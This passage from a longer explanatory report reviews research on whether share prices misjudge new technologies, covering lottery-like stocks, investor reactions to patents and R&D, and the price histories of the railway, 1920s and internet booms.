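Suppose investors pay $843 for a share of the hypothetical firm from the first section, whose expected value is $595. In 95 cases out of 100, the share is worth $100 and a short seller makes $743. In the other five, the seller has to buy the share back for $10,000 and loses $9,157, almost eleven times the sale price. The average profit is $248, but few investors can survive the loss. Short sellers also pay fees to borrow shares, and the lender may ask for the shares back early. A temporary rise in the price can also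 force a seller to buy the shares back before the bet pays off. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

Barberis and Huang tested how far short selling would correct the price in their model. With one lottery-like security, short selling reduces buyers' shortfall relative to the safe asset only from 4.7 to 4.6 percentage points a year. With ten unrelated securities, the shortfall is still significant, because ten short positions are too few to spread the risk that one of the securities pays off. With around 200, they expect the overpricing to be much smaller.

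The evidence fits this account. Conrad and colleagues found that shares with a high chance of a jackpot had relatively few institutional owners, and that these shares underperformed by much more when they were hard to bet against. Boyer and Vorkink interpret the enormous option premiums as payment to the dealers who sell the options and cannot fully hedge their risk. If so, option buyers pay more than the options return on average, but dealers bear risk to earn the difference.

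In *Skewness Sentiment and Market Anomalies*, Kumar, Motahari and Taffler (2023) tested whether skewness was only a stand-in for the cost of short selling. They ranked shares by how overpriced they looked on eleven traits that had predicted low returns in earlier research, such as rapid asset growth and low profitability. Among the shares that looked overpriced, those with high skewness had abnormal losses three to nine times as large as those with low skewness. The results held up after they accounted for short-selling costs and volatility. Overpriced-looking shares with low skewness did not do significantly worse than expected, so the difficulty of short selling alone did not produce low returns.

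Kumar and colleagues also found that, among customers of a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996, those with a stronger taste for skewed shares put more of their money into the overpriced group. Demand from individual investors appears to raise the price, and professionals' reluctance to bet against the shares appears to keep it high.

### When lottery stocks do not do badly

The effect depends heavily on whether the current owners have made or lost money. An, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Lottery-Related Anomalies*, used trading volumes over the previous five years to estimate the average price that the owners of each US share had paid. They then sorted shares into fifths by the owners' gain or loss and, separately, by how much the share resembled a lottery ticket. The most lottery-like fifth, judged by highest daily return, earned 1.38% a month less than the least lottery-like fifth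 where the owners had large losses, but 0.54% a month more where they had large gains.

The researchers repeated the test with four other measures of how closely a share resembles a lottery ticket. The table shows the monthly return of the most lottery-like fifth of shares minus that of the least lottery-like fifth, before adjusting for risk.

| Measure of resemblance to a lottery ticket | Owners have large losses | Owners have large gains |
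|---|---|---|
| Highest daily return last month | −1.38% | +0.54% |
| Predicted chance of a jackpot | −1.17% | +0.69% |
| Forecast skewness | −0.80% | −0.05% |
| Predicted chance of business failure | −0.92% | +0.24% |
| Predicted chance of bankruptcy, from accounts | −0.62% | +0.53% |

An and colleagues suggest that people who have lost money on a share want to break even, and that a lottery-like share gives them a chance to. Owners with gains have no such motive and may dislike the share's volatility. Probability weighting alone does not explain the difference, since it should make people overpay whether they have gained or lost. It may still explain part of the pattern, because lottery-like shares also did badly when their owners had neither gained nor lost much.

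The reversal among winners is less certain than the underperformance among losers. When the researchers estimated purchase prices from mutual fund holdings instead of trading volumes, the risk-adjusted gap among winners was close to zero, averaging −0.26% a month across the five measures, compared with −1.61% among losers. The safest conclusion is that lottery stocks with large past gains are not noticeably overpriced.

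An and colleagues' data also suggest that the overall effect is smaller than the first studies found. They excluded shares under $5, extended the sample to 2014 and sorted shares into fifths instead of tenths. Across all shares, the fifth with the highest daily returns trailed the fifth with the lowest by only 0.24% a month, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Adjusted for risk, the gap was 0.52% and clearly different from zero. Using fifths dilutes an effect that Bali and colleagues found mostly in the top two or three tenths, so the smaller effect is not a failed replication, but it is a reason not to apply the figure of 1% a month to every volatile share.

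The news behind a price jump also matters. *When are Extreme Daily Returns not Lottery?*, by Nguyen and Truong, separates large one-day gains that followed a company's earnings report from other large one-day gains. Earnings reports accounted for more than 18% of the best days in the top group. Shares that jumped on such a report did not have low returns afterwards, and their jumps did not predict further jumps. Investors therefore seem to overpay for shares that jump without much hard information, but not for shares of companies that have just reported good results. A successful product launch may be more like an earnings report, though it is less clear what a launch means for profits.

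In Kumar and colleagues' data, shares with a small chance of a very large payoff were overpriced mainly if there were already other reasons to think so. Shares that looked cheap on the eleven traits earned about the same whether or not they were highly skewed.

### How much a monthly gap says about a decade

How overpriced a share was depends on how long its low returns last, so one month's return is not enough to measure it. Suppose a share returns, on average, 1% a month less than it should until its price is fair again. If this takes one month, the share was 1% too expensive. If it takes a year, the share was 13% too expensive, and if it takes a decade, the price was 3.3 times its fair value.

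If the hypothetical firm has a 5% chance of a breakthrough, a price 13% too high would imply a probability of 5.8%, an error that hardly matters to a forecaster. A price 3.3 times too high would imply 19%, making it nearly useless for forecasting. Bali and colleagues report that the low returns continue after the first month, but their monthly sorts do not measure the total error for a typical share because shares move in and out of the top group. A buyer who paid 13% too much and held for ten years would lose about 1.2 percentage points of return a year.

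The theory does not settle the matter either, because its prediction depends on how often investors take stock of their gains and losses. If a breakthrough has a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, investors who consider the decade as a whole would treat that chance as 5.5%. Investors who consider one year at a time would face a chance of about 0.1% each year and treat it as 1.4%, which adds up to more than 13% over the decade. But they would also feel the losses along the way more often, which would make them less willing to hold the share.

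People in the experiments that Barberis and Huang describe also knew the odds. Nobody tells investors the odds of a technological breakthrough, and their estimates could be much too low. If the true chance were 1% and investors believed it was 0.05%, overweighting would lead them to treat it as about 1%, and the price could be right by accident. Their estimate has to be about twenty times too low to cancel out the overweighting in this example. An error that large is possible for an invention without precedent, but evidence about lottery stocks cannot show whether it happens.

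For evidence over longer periods, Barberis and Huang point to newly listed companies, whose returns over the three years after listing are highly skewed and have been low on average, although researchers disagree about how low. Much of these firms' value lies in possible future growth, so they resemble technology bets more closely than a volatile $6 share does. Another example is firms that own part of another listed company. In some cases the stake in the subsidiary made up a surprisingly large part of the parent's market value, and in extreme cases more than all of it, which implied that the parent's other businesses had negative value. Most of these subsidiaries worked with newer technologies than their parents. Overpayment for skewed shares could explain why the parent's other businesses looked cheap, but Barberis and Huang concede that it cannot explain a negative value. Researchers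 collected these cases because the prices were odd, so the cases do not show how investors usually price a new technology.

Petajisto's ten-year returns, described in the previous section, point the other way, since technology-heavy firms earned almost the same average as firms in general.

### Very large companies

The studies provide the least evidence on the largest companies. In the tenth of shares that Bali and colleagues ranked as most lottery-like, the median price was $6.47, and the firms were mostly small and their shares hard to trade. When they compared lottery-like shares with other shares of similar-sized firms, the gap in returns was 1.22% a month, slightly wider than before they controlled for size. However, that figure is an equally weighted average of ten size groups, so the gap could be absent among the biggest firms.

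A very large firm is also much less likely to be a lottery ticket in this sense. A company worth $3 trillion would have to add more than $5 trillion in a year to meet Conrad and colleagues' definition of a jackpot. Institutions own much of such companies, and the companies' shares are easy to borrow and sell short. If the companies have grown quickly because of a new technology, many of their shareholders also have large gains, and An and colleagues found little or no overpricing of lottery stocks when shareholders had such gains.

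Barberis and Huang's mechanism also requires the security to be small and independent of the rest of the market. A firm that already makes up several percent of every index fund does not offer investors a tiny chance of a fortune. Options on the whole market are consistent with this. The theory predicts that options far from the current price should be unusually expensive. This is true of options on individual shares, but not of stock index options that pay off after a large rise. Barberis and Huang think this is because institutions do much of the trading in index options, while speculators hoping to get rich prefer individual shares.

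Langlois (2020), in *Measuring skewness premia*, distinguishes a share's own skewness from its systematic skewness, which is its contribution to the skewness of the whole market. Using forecasts of both, he found that a portfolio built on systematic skewness earned a premium of 6% to 12% a year, while the evidence that a share's own skewness affects its return was less robust. Investors who like skewness in their overall wealth would accept a lower return on a share that adds to it. A low return on shares in a company large enough to lift the whole market could therefore reflect this preference, and would not prove that investors had misjudged the odds.

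Short selling is also riskier when many lottery stocks depend on the same technology. Short sellers can spread their risk across 200 unrelated lottery stocks, because only a few are likely to soar in any year. If all 200 firms depend on one invention, their shares could soar together and cause an enormous loss. Professionals would then have good reason not to short them, even if every share looked too expensive. The lottery-stock evidence therefore gives most reason to expect overpricing in a wave of small companies built around one new technology, particularly if individuals own most of the shares and have already lost money on them.

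## Do investors react too little to new inventions?

Firms that are good at research look underpriced, unlike lottery stocks, which look overpriced. Several teams of economists have found that these firms later earned abnormally high returns, as would happen if investors were slow to recognize the value of new inventions. This is the strongest evidence that markets give innovation too little weight. However, most of the extra returns were small and ended within two years, while a transformative technology can take decades to pay off.

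### Firms with a good research record

Firms that spend the same amount on research and development (R&D) can get very different results. Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2012), in *Misvaluing Innovation*, tested whether share prices reflect these differences. For each US firm, they used the previous eight years of data to estimate how strongly sales growth had followed R&D spending one, two, three, four and five years earlier. They averaged the five estimates into a score for research ability, which any investor could have calculated from published accounts.

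They then took the 30% of firms that spent the most on R&D relative to sales, and compared those with high and low ability. From 1980 to 2009, the high-ability firms earned an abnormal return of 0.78% a month and the low-ability firms −0.15%. An investor who bought the first group and sold the second short would have earned 0.93% a month, or about 11% a year. The high-ability firms also later obtained more patents and launched more new products. Neither heavy spending nor high ability predicted returns by itself, so investors seem to have missed what the two meant together.

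The 11% figure is imprecise. Only about ten firms a month qualified for the high-ability group, and the gap was 2.3 standard errors from zero. When Cohen and colleagues split firms at the median level of R&D instead, the group grew to 29 firms and the gap fell to 0.55% a month, but was 3.7 standard errors from zero. When they measured ability by profits instead of sales, the gap was 0.59% a month. A premium of around 7% a year may therefore be closer to the truth. The study also found gaps of 1.06% a month in the UK, 0.37% in Japan and 0.34% in Germany, which makes it less likely that the American result was a fluke.

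Most of the gap came from the firms that did well. Obstacles to short selling help keep lottery stocks overpriced, but they don't stop anyone from buying an underpriced share. If these firms were underpriced, investors must have overlooked them or thought them risky.

### Patents per research dollar and originality

Patent offices publish the details of patents, so researchers can use them to compare what firms have invented. In a 2013 paper, David Hirshleifer, Po-Hsuan Hsu and Dongmei Li studied innovative efficiency, the number of patents a firm receives per dollar of earlier R&D spending. In *The Efficient Innovation Premium*, LeCompte reports from a 2011 draft that efficient firms' stocks outperformed those of inefficient firms by 0.28% to 0.42% a month between 1981 and 2006.

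Cohen and colleagues reproduced this effect in their own data and found a return gap of about 0.32% a month. Almost all of it came from the poor returns of firms with few patents per dollar of research spending. Investors had mainly overpaid for unproductive research rather than underpaid for productive research.

The evidence on originality points more clearly to underpricing. Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li (2017), in *Innovative Originality, Profitability, and Stock Returns*, score a patent by the number of different technology classes among the earlier patents it cites, and a firm by the average score of the patents it received over five years. Affymetrix, which pioneered chips for analysing genes, scored highly because it borrowed manufacturing methods from the semiconductor industry. Its score rose from 8 in 1996 to 21 in 2006, while two direct competitors stayed between 3 and 5.

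Each June, Hirshleifer and colleagues sorted firms by originality, bought the top 30% and sold the bottom group short. This earned an abnormal return of 0.20% to 0.35% a month, depending on the risk model, but no significant abnormal return after the first year. The abnormal return was 0.82% to 1.08% a month among young firms with opaque accounts, which are hard to value, and close to zero among firms that were easy to value.

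Original firms had higher and steadier profits over the following five years. This appears to have surprised investors, since about a quarter of the original firms' abnormal return came in the three days around each quarterly earnings report, and those days make up only about 5% of trading days.

### Scoring a patent by its text

Citations show which earlier inventions a patent builds on, but not how unusual it is. In *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, Lyu and Xu (2024) measured this from the text of about 3.6 million US patents filed over nearly a century. They scored each patent by summing its textual similarity to every patent filed in the previous five years, so novel patents score low and imitative ones score high. The score uses only documents that existed when the patent was filed, so it doesn't depend on hindsight.

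Every month, Lyu and Xu sorted newly granted patents into ten groups by novelty and tracked the owners' share prices for five years. They controlled for industry, firm size and other traits that predict returns. In the first three days, prices rose by a similar amount whether the patent was novel or imitative. Over about the next two years, shares of firms with the most novel patents gained a further 1.5%, while shares of firms with the most imitative patents lost value.

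Investors therefore seem to have reacted too little to the novel patents and too much to the imitative ones. In a revised version of *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, Lyu and Xu (2025) estimate each drift at about 1%.

### Why noisy signals pull estimates toward the middle

Lyu and Xu explain both drifts with one model. Investors know how novel patents usually are, but can't tell exactly how novel a new one is. They receive a signal that is right on average but noisy, and combine it with what they already know:

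estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior average, where w = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

Here *σ* is how much novelty varies among patents and *ν* is how noisy the signal is. If the two are equal, investors put half the weight on the signal and half on the prior average. Suppose the prior average is 5 and a patent's true novelty is 10. The signal is 10 on average, so the average estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. More signals arrive later, and after *n* signals in total their combined weight is *n*/(*n* + 1).

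| True novelty | Average estimate at first | Error | Average estimate after four signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | +75% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | −25% | 9 |
| 20 | 12.5 | −38% | 17 |

Investors move their estimate only halfway from 5 to the true novelty, so their error grows as the true novelty gets further from 5. If more novel patents are also worth more, the most novel inventions start out the most underpriced, and their prices rise the most as investors learn. The model itself uses logarithms, which makes investors underestimate the most novel inventions even more. Leaving aside a correction for noise, they would estimate a novelty of 100 at about 22.

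The data fit the model fairly well. The drift generally falls from the most novel group to the least, though the pattern is noisy. Both drifts are weaker and end sooner for firms with many institutional owners, who should understand patents better than individuals. The evidence that novel patents are worth more is less convincing. Lyu and Xu estimate that the most novel patents are worth about $10 million more to their owners than the most imitative ones, but they base these values on the initial jump in the share price, which they argue is too small for novel patents.

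Investors in this model also may not be making a mistake. Someone who sees a signal of 10 is right to estimate 7.5, because many patents that look like a 10 are ordinary ones whose signal is too high. Investors undervalue truly novel patents and overvalue those that only look novel, but the errors cancel out, so nobody who sees only the signal can profit from them. Lyu and Xu consider this a limit on rationality, because investors could in principle work out a patent's novelty from its public text. But for most of the period since 1926, nobody could have compared a patent with everything filed in the previous five years.

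Prices could therefore be too low for the few inventions that turn out to be extraordinary, but correct on average across all the inventions that look extraordinary at the time.

A low price may also change what a firm does. When mutual funds had to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the firms they owned, a resulting 1% fall in a novel firm's share price was followed by 0.3% fewer novel patents and 0.14% more imitative ones over the next three years. Investors' doubts can partly justify a low price if they lead managers to drop an unusual idea.

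### Do investors neglect the unusual or the familiar?

Other evidence suggests that investors pay too much attention to unusual inventions. In *Innovation Search Strategy and Predictable Returns*, Fitzgerald, Balsmeier and colleagues (2021) compared firms that explore fields new to them with firms that exploit technology they already know. They measured this by the overlap between the technology classes of a firm's new and older patents, and by the share of its new patents that build mainly on knowledge it has used before.

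The exploiting firms' abnormal returns were typically 0.28 to 0.40 percentage points a month higher than those of the exploring firms. Their profits also beat analysts' forecasts, by about 3% for each standard deviation increase in a firm's focus on exploitation. One example is Andrx, a drug company that used its existing expertise to improve how older medicines release their ingredients. Its earnings beat forecasts for more than two years, and its share price rose fivefold. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that people find novelty exciting and that managers publicise their moves into new fields, so investors overlook the profits from refining something familiar.

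This does not contradict the results on originality, because Hirshleifer and colleagues measure how many fields a patent draws on, while Fitzgerald and colleagues measure whether those fields are new to the firm. A company that has combined optics and biology for ten years is original by the first measure and exploiting familiar fields by the second. In the data, the two traits are almost uncorrelated.

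The explanations are harder to reconcile. Hirshleifer and colleagues say that investors neglect original inventions because they are complex, while Fitzgerald and colleagues say they neglect familiar ones because they are dull. Limited attention could explain high returns for either kind of firm, which makes it a weaker explanation than either study suggests. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that the gap in returns was no wider when a firm's industry received unusually many patents, though investors should have been most distracted then.

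Direct measures of attention give better evidence. Chemmanur, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Economic Value of an Innovation When Some Investors Are Inattentive*, used media coverage and Google searches to measure how closely investors were following a firm when it received a patent. When investors were more attentive, the immediate price rise was larger and the later drift was smaller, as you would expect if some investors hear the news late.

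Recent studies of China suggest the same. Rong, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation, Transfer Efficiency, and Stock Returns*, found that patent counts predict returns for firms that are not state-owned, but less so when institutions and foreign investors hold more of the shares. Yu, Lin and Tian (2026), in *Market Reactions to Old Innovation News*, found that prices rise by about 0.22% on patent news that was already public.

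Investors seem to recognise novelty early where specialists watch closely. *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions* (Dang, Motohashi and Zhao, 2025) examines patents that US-listed drug companies received between 2000 and 2023. Share prices reacted almost as much when the patent office published an application as when it granted the patent, which was often years later. If the inventors had also described the invention in a scientific journal, the price already reacted to the article, and more strongly for novel inventions. Drug investors have good reason to read patents carefully because a single patent often protects a whole drug. The study does not test whether prices drifted afterwards, but it gives no sign that investors ignore novelty in general.

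Investors are slow to notice bad news about patents as well. Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022) found in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction* that overworked examiners approve weaker patents, and that firms whose patents they approved later had lower returns. Together with the downward drift after imitative patents, this suggests that investors treat patents as more alike than they are, overpaying for poor ones and underpaying for good ones. They don't necessarily underweight innovation as a whole.

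### Neglect or pay for risk?

High returns on innovative firms could also be fair compensation for risk. Research can fail, and a rival's invention can make a firm's products obsolete. Hirshleifer and colleagues think investor neglect is the more likely explanation but do not rule out risk.

The best argument that investors neglect original inventions is that the extra returns on original firms end quickly. If the premium were compensation for risk, it should last as long as the firms stay risky, but it disappears after a year, even though original firms remain more profitable for five years. The portfolio of original firms also tended to do well when the stock market fell, so investors should have accepted a lower return on it.

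Lyu and Xu likewise found that novel patents did not make a firm's shares more volatile, and that these shares moved less with the market than those of firms with imitative patents. Option prices implied that investors also expected these shares to be less volatile.

Some of the evidence on what investors expected is less settled. In the 2024 draft, analysts' forecast errors were about the same for novel and imitative patents. In a poster for a January 2025 conference, Lyu and Xu instead conclude that earnings forecasts are too pessimistic for firms with novel patents. The newer finding supports the neglect explanation, but it deserves less weight because the result changed between versions of the analysis.

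Earlier work found that a firm's accumulated R&D spending predicts high returns for up to ten years. This favours risk as the explanation, because investors would probably correct a mistake sooner. *Pricing Technological Innovators* (2023) ranks firms by their patents over the past year divided by their market value. A low share price raises this ratio, so it also picks out firms that are cheap because they are risky. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing R&D by sales.

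Risk-based theories differ on which firms should earn higher returns. *Technological innovation and stock returns* starts from the hypothesis that skilled innovators are less risky than unskilled ones and should therefore earn lower returns. If so, the high returns that Cohen and colleagues found for skilled innovators are even harder to explain as compensation for risk.

All these tests measure ordinary risk, such as monthly volatility and movement with the market. They make risk an unlikely explanation for the one-year premiums, but can't show how investors discount a rare, very large payoff.

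### Trading costs and later data

Hirshleifer et al. and Fitzgerald et al. both expect the returns to exceed trading costs, because their portfolios favour larger firms and change only once a year. That seems plausible for a premium of 3% or 4% a year, but doubtful for Lyu and Xu's drift, since a total cost of 0.5% to buy and sell the share would take half of a 1% gain over two years.

A bigger question is whether the premiums still exist. The patent data behind the originality and exploitation results end in 2006. The asset manager Mirova says in *Innovative originality, profitability, and stock returns* that the originality result has not been tested after 2010 or outside the United States. Investors have since been able to read about these effects, and software can now compare patents easily. The Chinese studies show that slow reactions still occur, but in a market where individual investors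 play a large part.

Better information seems to reduce the problem. Chen, Shane and colleagues found in *Long-term Growth Forecasts and Market Efficiency with Respect to the Innovative Efficiency* (2021) that prices reflect patents per research dollar more accurately when analysts publish credible forecasts of a firm's long-term growth.

### Breakthroughs or ordinary good patents?

Even if all these premiums came from underpricing, they would barely distort a forecast. The hypothetical firm from the first section has a 5% chance of a breakthrough and a fair price of $595. The table shows the breakthrough probability an observer would infer from the firm's share price if the share were underpriced by the full amount of each premium, using the top of the range where there is one.

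| Study | Trait that predicts high returns | Premium | Duration | Data end | Inferred chance (true: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Research ability with high spending | 0.93% a month | About one year | 2009 | 4.4% |
| Hirshleifer and colleagues | Originality | 0.20–0.35% a month | One year | 2008 | 4.8% |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Exploiting known technology | 0.28–0.40% a month | One year | 2008 | 4.7% |
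| Lyu and Xu | Novel patent | About 1% in total | Two years | 2021 | 4.9% |

In theory, investors could make a much larger error and correct it slowly. If they thought the chance of a breakthrough was 0.5% when it was really 5%, they would pay about $150 for a share worth $595. If they then learned the truth steadily over 30 years, the share would return an extra 4.7% a year, or about 26% over the first five years. Hirshleifer and colleagues followed original firms for five years and found no significant abnormal return after the first year. This suggests that investors were not making such an error about original firms in general. It doesn't rule out an error about a handful of firms, or one that investors discover all at once when a breakthrough arrives.

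The firms in these studies also differ greatly from the hypothetical one. A tenth of 3.6 million patents is 360,000, and very few of those can have changed a whole economy. Original firms have unusually steady profits, while a firm that depends on a breakthrough usually does poorly. Even Affymetrix, whose chips made it much easier to study genes, was acquired for only $1.3 billion in 2016.

Lyu and Xu come closest to testing for breakthroughs. They split patents by how much later patents resembled them, and found that the drifts came mainly from the influential ones. But investors could not have known at the time which patents would prove influential, so this split has the same flaw as picking past winners with hindsight. To test whether the shrinkage effect is as large for real breakthroughs as the model implies, researchers would need a sample of inventions that experts judged exceptional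 when they were new, including the many that came to nothing.

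## What happened to share prices in past technological revolutions?

Unlike nearly all the patents in the previous section, railways, electricity, cars and the internet changed whole economies. Each time, shares in the new sector soared and later crashed. Some investors still did very well, but their returns depended heavily on when they bought and how long they held. The record does not show that investors always undervalued or always overvalued these technologies, and economists disagree about whether the crashes corrected earlier overpricing.

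### Three British railway booms

*Investing in new industries*, a London Business School article by the finance professors Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, begins with British canal shares, which rose 140% between 1816 and 1824. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, and canal shares lost 70% over the next 25 years. Railway shares doubled in 1835 and then fell back to where they had started. They doubled again by 1845, then lost two thirds of their value by 1849.

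Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, describes promoters in the British railway boom of the 1830s who wanted to drive trains with sails or rockets. He also quotes a complaint in the Edinburgh Review that often "two, three or four rival lines have started simultaneously". Yet Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, counts this boom as profitable for investors, who earned more than the market did. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain invested the equivalent of about $2 trillion for the United States in 2010.

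The boom of the 1840s gave Britain a national railway network but was a disaster for its investors. Odlyzko told Harford that a third boom, in the 1860s, was also "a disaster for investors", and he thinks it is debatable whether the benefits to society outweighed their losses. Judging by their returns, investors paid too little for railway shares in the 1830s and too much in the 1840s and 1860s. The technology and the country were the same each time, so knowing that railways transformed the economy is not enough to tell whether their shares were cheap.

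Gareth Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) argues that railway investors in the 1840s were short-sighted but not irrational. They forecast the next few dividend changes well but could not predict later ones. He finds that railway shares were priced consistently with other shares throughout the boom, after allowing for short-term growth. This is only partly reassuring about transformative technologies, because most of their value lies in distant profits, which these investors got wrong.

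Even mature railways could disappoint investors. Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2008), in *How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, estimate that the major British companies generally earned less than their cost of capital after the mid-1870s. Shareholders in these companies had negative returns after 1897.

American railroads made up 63% of the US stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, yet Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* reports that their shares have beaten both the whole market and their newer competitors since 1900. Trucks, cars and airlines took much of the railroads' business, and in 1970 Penn Central became the largest bankruptcy the country had seen. But shareholders' returns depend on dividends and the price they pay, so a shrinking industry can beat a growing one if its shares start out cheap enough. The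 comparison begins about seventy years after the first American steam trains, so it doesn't cover the people who financed the original lines.

### Electricity and cars in the 1920s

Share prices soared in the 1920s as electricity made factories more efficient and more people bought cars. In the three years after the 1929 peak, US shares lost 80% of their value after inflation, according to an *Economist* article quoted in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009).

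*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) shows that the 1920s boom was strongest in a few industries. Shares in car makers, chemical firms, electrical equipment makers and utilities all more than doubled within two years and beat the market by more than 100 percentage points. Car shares had done so by March 1928, and within two years of that date they had fallen at least 40% from a later peak.

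These losses are weak evidence that investors had overestimated electricity or cars. Nearly all shares collapsed in the Great Depression, including those of firms that had little to do with either technology.

In a 2008 paper summarised in LeCompte's *Stock Returns for New Industries*, the economists Gerald Dwyer and Cora Barnhart followed car makers, aircraft makers, airlines, railroads and personal computer firms through their first 15 to 23 years. Average returns were positive and substantial, but a few companies produced most of them and many others failed. In every industry except cars, returns were low at first, then well above average, and then low again. Investors who were too sceptical early on and too enthusiastic later could have produced this pattern.

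Dwyer and Barnhart also calculated Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above the interest rate by its standard deviation. Only aircraft makers had a higher ratio than the market. That does not prove that investors overpaid for the others, because a Sharpe ratio counts all of a portfolio's volatility, including the part that someone who owns many other shares can diversify away.

### The internet

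The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a peak of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78%, back to 1,114. A narrower index of US technology shares rose ninefold and then lost 82%, according to London Business School.

The table compares this with the earlier booms. The third column shows how someone who bought before the boom had done by the bottom of the crash. The last column shows how many times as much a buyer at the bottom ended up with as a buyer at the peak, if both held for the same length of time.

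| Boom | Rise, then fall | Early buyer's gain or loss at the bottom | Advantage of buying at the bottom over buying at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| British canals, from 1816 | +140%, then −70% | −28% | 3.3 times |
| British railways, 1835 | +100%, then −50% | 0% | 2 times |
| British railways, to 1849 | +100%, then −67% | −33% | 3 times |
| US technology, to 2002 | +800%, then −82% | +62% | 5.6 times |

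The canal and railway figures leave out dividends, which are one reason investors in the 1830s could earn good returns even though the share price ended where it began.

Technology shares later recovered. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) gives the sector's average return over the past 29 years as 14.1% a year, compared with 10.0% for the whole US market. At those rates, a dollar invested for 29 years grows to about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the market. Even people who bought technology shares in March 2000 and never sold are now ahead of the market.

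That last result depends on the end date, so it doesn't prove that the peak prices were too low. The biggest technology companies are now also the main beneficiaries of the AI boom. If AI shares are overpriced today, the measured returns for people who bought in 2000 are partly inflated.

The sector's success also did not extend to new companies in general. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton divided UK shares by how long each company had been listed and tracked the groups from 1980 to 2015. Investors in companies listed for more than twenty years ended up with almost three times as much money as investors in companies listed for three years or less.

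### What usually follows when an industry doubles

These cases are famous partly because they ended in crashes. Eugene Fama, who has long doubted that bubbles exist, argues that a price rise is a bubble only if its end can be predicted, and that nobody has found a way to do this. Greenwood and colleagues tested his claim using a rule that doesn't depend on hindsight.

"Bubbles for Fama" (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) examined 48 US industries from 1926 to 2014, looking for run-ups in which an industry returned at least 100% over two years, both outright and relative to the market. To exclude recoveries from a slump, it also required a return of at least 50% over five years. Of the 40 run-ups that qualified, 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% from a peak at some point in the next two years.

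On average, the 40 industries returned 7% over the next year and 0% over the next two years. The stock market also returned 0% over the same two years, so Fama is right in the sense that buyers did no worse than other shareholders. But Treasury bills returned about 10%, so it was a poor time to own any shares.

The average combines very different outcomes. Over two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% and the others gained 46%. Crashes were much more likely after larger rises.

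| Rise over the previous two years | Chance of a crash, US industries | Chance of a crash, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Crashes were common but hard to profit from. Before the 21 crashes, each industry's shares rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after they had doubled, so a short seller who correctly predicted a crash could have gone broke before it came. Health care shares did not crash within the two years. They doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

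Large further gains were rarer than crashes. Of the industries that doubled, 18% went on to beat Treasury bills by 40% or more over the next two years, and the proportion was somewhat lower after larger rises. The 15 US industries that rose by at least 150% trailed the market by about 10% over the next two years, though this gap could easily be due to chance. Investors therefore seem to have priced typical booms about right and may have paid too much in the most extreme ones.

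### How uncertainty about growth raises a price

Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argue that even the Nasdaq's peak may have been reasonable. They published the argument in 2006, and an earlier version is Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*. It begins with the textbook formula for the price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend:

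price ÷ dividend = 1 / (r − g)

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the rate at which the dividend grows forever. With a discount rate of 8% and certain growth of 4%, the ratio is 1 / (0.08 − 0.04) = 25.

Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, so the average is still 4%. If growth is 1%, the share is worth 1 / 0.07, or about 14 times its dividend. If growth is 7%, the share is worth 1 / 0.01, or 100 times its dividend. A buyer who doesn't know which it will be should pay the average, about 57 times the dividend. Uncertainty has more than doubled the price, because fast growth adds much more value than slow growth takes away. Seven eighths of the price comes from the fast-growth case.

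An observer who ignored the uncertainty would infer from 57 that investors expect growth of 6.25% a year, when they actually expect 4%.

The same arithmetic implies that the price is volatile. If the probability of fast growth falls from 50% to 40%, the ratio falls from 57 to about 49, a drop of 15%. If investors learn that growth will be 1%, the share loses three quarters of its value. That crash would not show that 57 was too high, because investors were equally likely to learn that growth would be 7%, which would have raised the share's value by three quarters.

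The formula is sensitive to the most extreme possible growth rates. In Pástor and Veronesi's example, a share has a discount rate of 20% and a price of 50 times its dividend. If growth is certain, it must be 18% to justify the price. If growth could lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. But the top of that range is 19.99%, just below the discount rate. The fastest tenth of growth rates accounts for about two thirds of the price, even though no company can grow at almost 20% a year forever.

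Pástor and Veronesi's full model avoids this problem by assuming that competitors eliminate a firm's unusually high profits after 20 years on average. It also uses book value (a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts) instead of dividends, because many technology firms paid no dividends. On the day the Nasdaq peaked, its firms were worth 8.55 times their book value.

Suppose investors want an extra 3% a year for holding shares instead of safe assets, and expect Nasdaq firms' yearly profits, as a percentage of book value, to be 3 points higher than other firms'. If they are certain of this advantage, the model gives Nasdaq firms a value of 4.87 times book value. If their beliefs about it have a standard deviation of 3.38 points, the value rises to 8.55 times book value.

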